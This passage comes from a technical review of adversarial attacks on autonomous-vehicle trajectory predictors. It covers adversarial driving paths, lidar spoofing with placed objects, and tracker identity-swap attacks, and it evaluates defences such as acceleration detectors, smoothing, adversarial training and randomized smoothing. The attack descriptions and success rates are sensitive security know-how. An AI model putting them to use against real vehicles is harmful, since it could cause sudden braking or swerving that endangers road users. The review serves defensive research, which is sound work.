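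Two case studies by Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. In one, small speed changes made a car ahead appear to be braking, and smoothing the histories helped. In the other, a smooth path hid a real lane change, so the ego vehicle recognized it 2.5 seconds late, and smoothing did not help.

### Forecasting the other traffic

An attacker who computes a path in advance must also forecast where other road users will be, because the predictor uses their histories too. In the test mentioned earlier, the attack by Zhang and colleagues kept 95% of its effect when forecasts from GRIP++, which was also the predictor under attack, replaced the other road users' true paths. The attacker knew the first three seconds of true movement and computed the attacking vehicle's path for the next three.

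The 95% is an average over six error measures. The ADE was 6.82 m, compared with 7.14 m when the attacker knew the true paths. Only the forward error fell noticeably, from 4.80 to 3.92 m. The true-path figures match those from the main experiment, which used 100 scenes rather than the 75 in this test, so the choice of scenes may explain part of the difference.

Errors in forecasting the surrounding traffic therefore seem to matter little, but the predictor received the attacking vehicle's positions exactly as computed. An attacker who wants the ego vehicle to brake must also anticipate the ego vehicle's path, since a falsely predicted lane change far behind it has no effect.

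Zhang and colleagues also reproduced an attack on Baidu Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo's predictor, a recurrent neural network, took two seconds of history at 10 Hz as input. It forecast a lane change that the attacking vehicle never made, and the simulated ego vehicle braked. This shows that the attack can change the behavior of a complete planner and isn't limited to 2 Hz data. However, they describe only one scenario, give no success rate, and don't say whether the history came from Apollo's own detector and tracker or from exact positions supplied by the simulator.

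### Reaching the predictor through the sensors

The cardboard attack of Lou and colleagues requires no driving. It first finds an error in a parked car's detected position and heading that would make the predictor forecast the car moving towards the ego vehicle's planned path. It then looks for an arrangement of objects that makes the lidar detector produce roughly that error.

The search concentrates on the newest entry in the history. When Lou and colleagues changed only this entry, the average distance between Trajectron++'s forecast and the ego vehicle's planned path fell from 6.3 to 2.7 m. Changing only the oldest of the five entries reduced it to 6.1 m. Focusing on the newest entry also makes the timing easier. The objects stay where they are, so the attack depends on the ego vehicle reaching a certain point on the road, regardless of its speed on the way there.

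Lou and colleagues used the annotated 2 Hz frames of 100 nuScenes scenes to search for an attack, then tested it on frames from the 20 Hz recordings, chosen to imitate driving at 0.5 to 1.5 times the original speed. Yu and colleagues used the same two rates but kept the original speed. The 20 Hz recordings include views from points between the annotated frames, so they are useful for testing sample timing. These tests probably don't show that the attacks work on a predictor that reads 20 positions per second, since both teams used Trajectron++ as trained for nuScenes.

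Both teams measured how close the false forecast came to the ego vehicle's planned path, how far the planner then changed that path, and how often the forecast and the planned path overlapped (the collision rate). In Lou and colleagues' best result, the collision rate was 63% and the plan moved by 2.2 m on average. These overlaps are not crashes; the danger comes from the ego vehicle's response. In a test with a smaller search, more than half of 400 plans changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

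On a real road, a test car with a lidar drove past a parked car at 5 or 10 km/h. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 passes, where success meant an average change of more than 1 m in the planned path. Objects in random places did not succeed in any of ten passes. When the test car drove 1 m to the left or right of the expected line, the attack succeeded in five of ten passes.

Lou and colleagues ran the driving software on the recordings afterwards, so the test car never reacted to the attack. The low speeds may also have made the attack easier. In two seconds, a car covers 5.6 m at 10 km/h but 28 m at 50 km/h, so its view of the parked car changes much more at the higher speed.

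### How long the false forecast lasts

Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades once the ego vehicle has passed the chosen point, because the false position becomes an older, less influential part of the history. Yu and colleagues therefore looked for arrangements that disturb several successive frames. They compared their method with the earlier one on 50 recorded scenes. The table shows how often the forecast collided with the planned path at the chosen point and at the three time steps before it.

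| Time step | Lou and colleagues' method | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before | 26% | 38% |
| Two steps before | 10% | 58% |
| One step before | 24% | 52% |
| At the chosen point | 42% | 64% |

The newer method's effect lasts longer during the approach to the chosen point. If the steps are the half-second frames used in planning, they span 1.5 seconds. But they all come before that point, so the comparison does not directly test the fading that Lou and colleagues describe, which happens after it.

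The newer method also works better when the ego vehicle is away from its expected position. Yu and colleagues report a collision rate of 62% at a deviation of 1 m, compared with 12% for the older method. The advantage was smaller when they tested the same arrangements on another predictor, AgentFormer. The newer method still brought the forecast closer to the planned path (7.7 m away on average, compared with 8.4 m) and changed the plan more (by 1.7 m, compared with 1.4 m), but its collision rate was slightly lower (26%, compared with 28%). Yu and colleagues did no road tests.

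### What realism means when the history is false

A history produced by deceiving the sensors need not be drivable. If a parked car's newest position jumps by 1 m, a real car starting from rest would have to accelerate at at least 8 m/s² to cover that distance in half a second, or 200 m/s² to cover it in a tenth of a second. No ordinary car could make the jump sideways. The history would fail the drivability tests from earlier sections, but the predictor may still receive it.

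An attacker therefore cannot produce a history that fails a drivability test by driving it, but may still be able to produce it by attacking the sensors. A sensor attack is realistic if a physical arrangement can produce the false detections, the tracker accepts them as the same car, and no plausibility check rejects them. Lou and colleagues address the first requirement by keeping each error within the range they observed when placing objects around cars. The position errors were mostly below 1 m.

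The tracker also limits how far a false position can jump. It links a detection to an existing track only if the detection is close enough to the object's predicted position. If the jump is too large, the tracker may start a new track, and the false history is lost. *BankTweak*, which presents a different attack on trackers, reports that adjusting this distance limit easily counters earlier attacks that shift detected positions. But a very strict limit could also make the tracker lose a real car that brakes or swerves hard.

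The ego vehicle can use drivability as a check of its own. Lou and colleagues tested one that compares each change of heading with the most a car could turn in that time:

largest change of heading = v·Δt·tan(φ_max) / L

Here φ_max is the largest steering angle and L is the wheelbase. The check flagged a scene if at least two frames exceeded the limit, and caught 178 of 400 attacked scenes. PercepGuard, an existing method that checks whether a detected box's motion fits its object type, caught 4 of 400.

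The heading check was lenient. Lou and colleagues set φ_max to 1 radian and L to 2.5 m, which permits a turning radius of 1.6 m, about a third of what an ordinary car needs. A realistic steering limit would probably catch more attacks. It might also flag more harmless scenes, because detectors sometimes confuse the front and back of a parked car. Lou and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate.

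Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew up rules for when an error passes from one part of a driving system to the next. By their rules, an error must affect several frames to mislead the tracker and reliably affect every frame to mislead the predictor, although the tracker can fill some gaps. Affecting every frame is hard, especially over a long history. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each frame, it succeeds throughout a five-position history 59% of the time, but throughout a twenty-position history only 12% of the time.

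The rules are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the requirement for prediction seems too strict, because Lou and colleagues more than halved the distance between the forecast and the planned path by changing a single entry. Reliable errors in every frame may matter more for keeping the ego vehicle misled than for causing one bad forecast.

### When the tracker confuses two road users

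An attacker can make the tracker produce a false history just by moving normally in front of the sensors. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvTraj, which finds paths that make a tracker swap the identities of two people. The detector's output for both people stays correct throughout.

The attacked trackers predict each person's next position with a Kalman filter that assumes steady movement, then match detections to predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. If one person changes speed abruptly near another, swapping their detections can give a smaller total mismatch than matching them correctly. Some of the trackers also compare appearance, which helps when the two people are dressed differently.

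A predictor that relies on these identities would receive a history that starts with one person's movement and continues with the other's. This combined history can be infeasible even when both people walked feasible paths, because it contains a jump that neither made.

In the CARLA simulator, AdvTraj succeeded in every run against SORT, the tracker it was designed for. Against five other trackers it succeeded in 45 to 93% of runs, while 0 to 16% of ordinary crossings caused a mix-up. The simulation limited the attacker's speed to 3.5 m/s, but the published method does not limit acceleration. At ten frames per second, a simulated walker could reverse direction at full speed between two frames, an acceleration of 70 m/s². It is unclear how often the attack used such movements.

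The trials with real people are better evidence of what a person can do. Volunteers from the research team used simple changes of pace instead of computed paths, and succeeded in up to 45% of attempts. In the two settings where they reached 45%, the same tracker made mistakes in 14% and 20% of ordinary crossings. Against StrongSORT, which adapts its filter and compares appearance, the volunteers succeeded in only one of six settings, and there in 15% of attempts.

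These results transfer only partly to cars. The driving tests used pedestrians, and the trackers matched flat boxes in images from one camera. Wang, Man and colleagues suggest that a tracker that also uses each object's distance, for example from lidar, should be harder to confuse. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* reports that trackers that carry a learned description of each object from frame to frame have other weaknesses.

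### What researchers have tested on roads

None of these studies shows a self-driving car on a real road reacting to an adversarial history. The closest is Lou and colleagues' test, which used real lidar recordings but ran the driving software afterwards.

| Attack | Recorded driving data | Simulation | Real-world recordings, analysed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving an adversarial path | Most experiments, including Zhang and colleagues' forecast test | One reported scenario with Apollo 6.0, and AdvDO's examples in CARLA | None |
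| Making the lidar misjudge a parked car | 100 scenes (Lou and colleagues) and 50 scenes (Yu and colleagues) | None | 20 main passes at 5 or 10 km/h |
| Making a tracker swap two people | None | 100 runs in each of three scenarios | 40 attempts in each of two driving scenarios, plus rooftop-camera trials |

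## What unrealistic attacks do to conclusions about robustness and defence

Nearly all attacks on trajectory predictors run on recorded or simulated data, so researchers mainly use them to judge how robust a predictor is and whether a defence works. Both judgements depend on why the forecast went wrong, which is hard to identify when an attack isn't limited to motions a vehicle can make.

### Three explanations for a large error

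A large error under attack can mean that the predictor is fragile, so that a small change that a driver could make causes a bad forecast. It can also mean that the history was physically impossible and unlike anything in the training data. Or the changed history may describe a different manoeuvre, in which case the new forecast may be sensible and looks wrong only because it is compared with the recorded future.

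Schumann and colleagues argued in 2025 that impossible inputs probably explain more of the published errors than predictor failures do, especially when an attack changes positions. Limiting the attack to drivable histories is one way to test this, and on L-GAP it cut the ADE from about 4 m to 1 m. But limits can also make the search less effective, as probably happened when Cao and colleagues corrected the search attack. Random noise is a useful second control, because it can be just as impossible without being aimed at the predictor.

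The 2026 smoothing study by Schumann and colleagues happens to include such a control. They added random errors of 25 cm to every position in unattacked histories and averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy copies. If the positions are a tenth of a second apart, errors of that size make the car appear to accelerate at about 60 m/s². On the roundabout recordings (rounD), this noise raised ADAPT's ADE from 0.54 to 1.50 m, while an attack restricted to drivable movements and the same 25 cm limit raised it only to 0.66 m. ADAPT evidently handles impossible histories badly even without an attack, so a position attack on it might measure little more than this weakness. On L-GAP, the same noise did not change Trajectron++'s ADE of 0.47 m, although averaging the forecasts may have hidden individual errors that cancelled out.

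A researcher can check whether an altered history still fits the recorded future by giving it to a second predictor. If that predictor still forecasts the recorded future accurately, the history still fits, and the first predictor's error is a real failure. If the second predictor also fails, the result is less informative, because both predictors could share a weakness.

### What impossible histories can still show

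There is a reasonable argument for testing with impossible inputs. The histories within half a metre of the original are mostly undrivable, but they include every drivable history in that range, so the worst error over all of them is at least as large as the worst error over the drivable ones. If an engineer could prove that no change of up to half a metre raises a predictor's error above 1 m, then no driver could raise it above 1 m with a change of that size. The proof would need no vehicle model or assumption about friction.

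PGD doesn't provide such a proof, because it finds bad histories but can't rule out worse ones. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the attack had no physical limits. The bound may also be too loose to be useful, because a predictor can fail badly on zigzags that no car could drive and still perform well on everything else.

Impossible histories can also reveal what a predictor relies on. Zhang and colleagues found from their attacks that FQA depends mainly on the last two positions, which holds whether or not a car could drive those histories. Some impossible histories do reach predictors, through tracking errors or deliberate interference with the sensors.

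| Attack result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Large error from an impossible history | The predictor is sensitive to this change, which matters if sensors or trackers can produce it | Whether a driver could cause the error |
| Large error from a drivable history, measured against the recorded future | A driver could move the forecast this far from the recording | Whether the new forecast is wrong |
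| Large error from a drivable history, measured against a drivable future that follows it | A driver could cause a wrong forecast | Whether the ego vehicle would react dangerously |
| Small error after an attack | This search found nothing worse | Whether a better search would |

### Detecting attacks by their accelerations

Zhang and colleagues based their defences on the observation that acceleration changes often in adversarial histories but rarely in normal ones. Their simplest detector raises an alarm if the variance of a car's acceleration over the history exceeds a threshold. They also trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the size and direction of the accelerations, but the variance rule worked better. On three-second histories from Apolloscape, it caught 88% of the adversarial ones and raised false alarms on 27% of the normal ones.

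That false-alarm rate is far too high for a detector that triggers an emergency response. If one history in a thousand were adversarial, only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine. With ten cars in view and independent errors, the detector would raise at least one false alarm 96% of the time. Noise may partly cause the high rate, since Apolloscape's recorded accelerations vary more than ordinary driving can easily explain.

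A lower threshold would catch more attacks but wouldn't separate gentle ones from normal driving. The table shows the variance for three histories, each with six exact positions at 2 Hz. The zigzag goes 0.2 m to each side, and the drift is the earlier example that moves half a metre to the side and back over three seconds. In the last row, a car starts braking at 3 m/s² one second into the history.

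| History | Estimated accelerations (m/s²) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 3.2, −3.2, 3.2, −3.2 | 10.2 |
| Smooth drift | 0.5, −0.5, −1.0, −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary braking | 0, −1.5, −3.0, −3.0 | 1.5 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the drift would also flag the braking car. The hidden lane change mentioned earlier was an attack of this kind, and it doubled the average error to the right from 0.61 to 1.22 m. Zhang and colleagues explain that smoothing and data augmentation failed because the path was already smooth and natural.

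Later attacks are designed to produce smooth paths. The histories that Yin and colleagues generated lack the sudden steering that a detector of jagged paths is built to catch, and the control attacks on L-GAP needed only gentle accelerations.

Schumann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that simple filters on acceleration and curvature could easily catch position attacks in the real world. This is plausible for L-GAP, because they had smoothed its recordings and the position attacks required accelerations of around 50 m/s². But on a live 10 Hz tracker with independent position errors of 10 cm, even ordinary cars would appear to accelerate at 24 m/s². The filter would have to smooth the history first, and might then miss part of the attack.

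### What smoothing and augmentation achieved

Zhang and colleagues smoothed histories by replacing each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. For data augmentation, they randomly changed half of the training histories within the same limits as their attack, and doubled the maximum length of training. They tested these defences on Apolloscape against an attacker who knew about them and could compute gradients through the smoothing.

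| Defence | Error under attack | Error on normal histories |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, with smoothing in training and use | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every history in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only the histories that the detector flags | −12% | +6% |

Smoothing histories only when the predictor is in use makes its forecasts less accurate in normal driving, because it never saw smoothed histories in training. The two components also suit different predictors. Augmentation alone reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, while smoothing helped FQA. In the fake lane change described earlier, training the predictor with the defences reduced the leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 m and the ego vehicle's braking from 12 to 6 m/s².

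*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) retested these defences on AgentFormer and nuScenes with shifts of up to 1 m. Augmentation with smoothing in training reduced the ADE under attack by 23% but raised the normal ADE by 15%. Detection followed by smoothing reduced the ADE under attack by 11% and raised the normal ADE by 9%. These results agree well with the original ones, given the different predictor and data, and the agreement suggests that the defences modestly reduce error under attack while noticeably increasing it on normal inputs.

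### Detectors that look at the surrounding traffic

A detector can also check whether a movement makes sense on a particular road. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) reused the internal scene descriptions of a network trained to predict trajectories from maps and nearby traffic. They then trained a second network to give normal scenes similar codes and attacked scenes codes that differ from the normal ones. An SVM then classifies each scene as normal or attacked.

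Another version needs no examples of attacks. It learns to compress and reconstruct normal driving, and flags any history it reconstructs badly. Its compressed code has separate parts for the driver's intended direction and for how closely the driver follows the car ahead.

Jiao and colleagues tested both detectors on the two Argoverse datasets, using twenty positions over two seconds. Some attacks aimed to cause any large error, and others a sideways one. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked history as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

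| Detector | Attacks aiming for any error | Sideways attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on accelerations | 0.59–0.63 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Trained on normal and attacked scenes | 0.93–0.94 | 0.98 |
| Trained on normal scenes only | 0.77–0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |

The comparison makes the new detectors look somewhat better than it should, because it includes the SVM, the weaker of Zhang and colleagues' two methods, but not the variance rule. One published score must also be wrong. Jiao and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.99 at a setting that catches 80% of attacks, but F1 cannot exceed 0.89 at that setting, even with no false alarms.

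The detectors performed worse on unfamiliar attacks. The best detector's score fell from 0.93 to 0.89 when it had trained only on sideways attacks and had to find the other kind. The corresponding F1 scores imply that, when it caught 80% of attacks, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 82% to 62%. All of the test attacks changed positions, so the results don't show how well the detectors would find histories computed from acceleration and steering. Jiao and colleagues also did not test an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

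Fan, Wang and Li published an attack in 2024 and followed it with an unsupervised detector that same year. Schumann and colleagues (2026) single out the detector as a way for a self-driving car to avoid being misled, and describe other work on defences as very limited. They overlook several earlier defences. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists adversarial training, augmentation and a method based on causal inference, though it criticizes the field for concentrating on white-box attackers.

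### Training on adversarial histories

In adversarial training, the predictor is given histories altered by an attack and learns to forecast the recorded future anyway. If an altered history no longer fits that future, this teaches the predictor to ignore real signs of a manoeuvre. Realistic attacks should therefore be better for training, and Cao and colleagues concluded from their AdvDO experiments that realism is essential.

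One version of AgentFormer was trained with the search attack and another with AdvDO, and both attacks were then run on each version. A miss is a forecast that is wrong by more than a set distance.

| Training | Misses, no attack | Off-road forecasts, no attack | ADE, search attack | ADE, AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.2% | 4.7% | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
| With the search attack | 37.8% | 10.2% | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
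| With AdvDO | 35.1% | 8.1% | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

Training with AdvDO beat training with the search attack in every column of the results table. It removed 54% of the error AdvDO had added, the improvement Cao and colleagues report in their introduction. But both adversarially trained predictors did worse than the standard one on unaltered histories and under the search attack.

Training with the search attack made the predictor more vulnerable to that same attack, which is odd because adversarial training normally helps most against the attack it uses. Unrealistic paths may be the cause, but only about a tenth of the search attack's histories broke the curvature limit in the main tests. Unstable training could also explain the result. AdvDO is both stronger and more realistic than the search attack, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two properties. Cao and colleagues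 call the work preliminary, and it covers one predictor on one dataset.

RobustTraj, the defence that Cao, Xu and colleagues propose in their other 2022 paper, is the best evidence that realism is not essential. Its training attack shifts positions by up to 0.5 or 1 m without any vehicle limits. The results for AgentFormer on nuScenes were:

| Training | ADE, no attack | ADE, shifts up to 0.5 m | ADE, shifts up to 1 m |
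|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 8.57 m |
| Basic adversarial training | 2.52–2.56 m | 3.81 m | 6.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91–1.95 m | 2.73 m | 2.86 m |

AgentFormer draws random numbers to produce several possible futures, which makes the attack's gradients unreliable. Unlike basic adversarial training, RobustTraj replaces the random draw with its most likely value while computing the attack. It also trains on unaltered histories alongside attacked ones and penalizes large changes in the network's internal description of the history.

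The method uses a bicycle model only to create additional training drives. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, these drives reduced the ADE without an attack from 2.23 to 2.14 m and hardly changed the ADE under attack (3.71 and 3.69 m). Nearly all of the robustness therefore came from training on position changes that no one had checked for drivability.

In a test with a planner, attacks led to ten collisions with the standard predictor and none with the RobustTraj version. But the final tests used the same kind of position attack as the training, so they don't show how RobustTraj would perform against AdvDO. Running AdvDO on it would be a simple way to learn whether robustness to impossible histories carries over to drivable ones.

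Lou and colleagues tried adversarial training against their cardboard attack, training Trajectron++ for ten more passes over data that included the false histories. They found a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and they point out that the defender has to know the attack method in advance.

### Averaging forecasts over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing doesn't depend on a particular attack. It makes N copies of a history, adds different random noise ε to each, and averages the forecasts:

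g(X) = (1/N) · Σ P(X + ε_i), summed over i = 1, …, N

Schumann and colleagues used N = 20 in their 2026 study. The averaging does nothing for a predictor that responds in proportion to its input. For example, the toy predictor's forecast, 2b − a, stays the same on average when random errors are added to a and b. Averaging helps when a tiny change in the input makes the forecast jump, because the copies fall on both sides of the jump.

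They compared noise on positions with noise on control inputs. In the control version, they recover the accelerations and curvatures, add noise to those and compute a new path with the vehicle model. To make the two versions comparable, they choose the acceleration noise so that it adds up to a position error of about σ by the end of the history:

σ_a = σ·√3 / (√(H³)·Δt²)

For twelve positions sampled at 10 Hz, a σ of 0.25 m corresponds to acceleration noise of about 1 m/s², so the copies stay nearly drivable. Independent position noise of the same size makes the acceleration estimates wrong by about 61 m/s².

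The attacks in this study change acceleration and steering while keeping the future close to the recorded path. The table shows the ADE in metres on rounD with σ = 0.25 m. In the last two rows, the predictor was also trained on noisy histories.

| Defence | Trajectron++: no attack | 0.25 m limit | 1 m limit | ADAPT: no attack | 0.25 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
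| Position noise | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| Control noise | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| Position noise, also in training | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.724 | 1.174 | 1.185 | 1.206 |
| Control noise, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.685 |

Training Trajectron++ with control noise removed about 90% of the error under attack at the 0.25 m limit, but it tripled the error on normal histories. On average, the defence adds 0.26 m of error to a normal forecast and removes 4.5 m from an attacked one, so it lowers the overall average error only if more than about one history in 18 is adversarial. Average error is a crude measure of danger, though, and an extra 26 cm may often be harmless.

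Realistic noise was not always the better defence. Without retraining, position noise protected Trajectron++ more than control noise did, even though it produces physically impossible copies of the history. Adding more control noise increased the error under attack, which at σ = 1 m and the 0.25 m limit reached 10.6 m, twice the error with no defence. ADAPT showed the reverse pattern, since position noise nearly tripled its normal error and control noise slightly reduced it.

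On L-GAP, where Schumann and colleagues did not retrain the predictors, smoothing hardly helped Trajectron++. Position noise of 0.25 m reduced its average displacement error at the 1 m limit from 2.06 to 2.02 m. Control noise of the same size reduced ADAPT's error from 2.95 to 1.43 m without affecting its normal accuracy.

Some of the improvement may come from how forecasts are scored. Averaging forecasts brings the predicted paths closer together, which lowers average displacement error (ADE) even if the averaged path falls between two manoeuvres and no driver would take it.

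The larger uncertainty is whether the attacks took the defence into account. Schumann and colleagues do not say, but their figures suggest that the attacks did not. When Trajectron++ had trained with control noise of 1 m, its error was 0.916 m without an attack and 0.892 m with one, so an attacker targeting the smoothed predictor could have caused a larger error by leaving the history unchanged. A fair test would compute gradients through the averaging, as Zhang and colleagues did for their smoothing defence. Schumann and colleagues also leave a mathematical guarantee for future work. Randomized smoothing theory can be used to prove a limit on how far small input changes move the averaged forecast, which would turn the worst-case argument for impossible inputs into a bound.

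### Are realistic attacks weak?

The strength of realistic attacks depends heavily on the predictor, and also on the data. On rounD, an attack limited to 0.25 m raised the ADE of Trajectron++ 43-fold, while ADAPT's error rose by only 22%. On L-GAP, ADAPT's error rose by 60% and that of Trajectron++ by 40%. The 2025 experiments on L-GAP suggested that realistic attacks are weak, because realistic limits removed most of the added error, but the rounD result shows that this is not a general rule.

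The smoothing results help explain why the error of Trajectron++ reached 4.989 m. An earlier section suggested that converting positions to control inputs and back might have caused much of this error, even without an attack. Adding control noise to unattacked histories involves a similar conversion, but the ADE of Trajectron++ was then only 0.533 m. Conversion alone is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless the attack's conversion includes additional steps.

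A change in what the histories meant is also unlikely to be the main cause of the error. After training with control noise, Trajectron++ predicted the recorded future with an average error of 0.49 m from histories attacked under the same limit, so those histories must still have contained enough information to predict it. Most of the original error therefore probably came from a real weakness in the standard predictor.

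It is unclear whether a car could drive the histories, because the attack still has no grip limit. However, its curvature limit allows only 3.2 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration at 8 m/s, which dry tyres could often provide at roundabout speeds. Checking each history against the friction circle would show how much of the 4.989 m remains.
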